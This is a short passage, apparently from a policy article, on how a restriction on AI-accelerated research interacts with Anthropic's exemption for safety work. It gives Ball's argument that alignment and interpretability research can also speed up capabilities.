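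A broad restriction could make AI failures harder to correct, because companies' safety work depends on AI. Anthropic's exemption for safety work is meant to avoid this. But Ball notes that research on alignment and on how models work internally can also make models more capable. A narrow exemption would block some useful safety research, while a broad one would let some of the acceleration continue as safety work.
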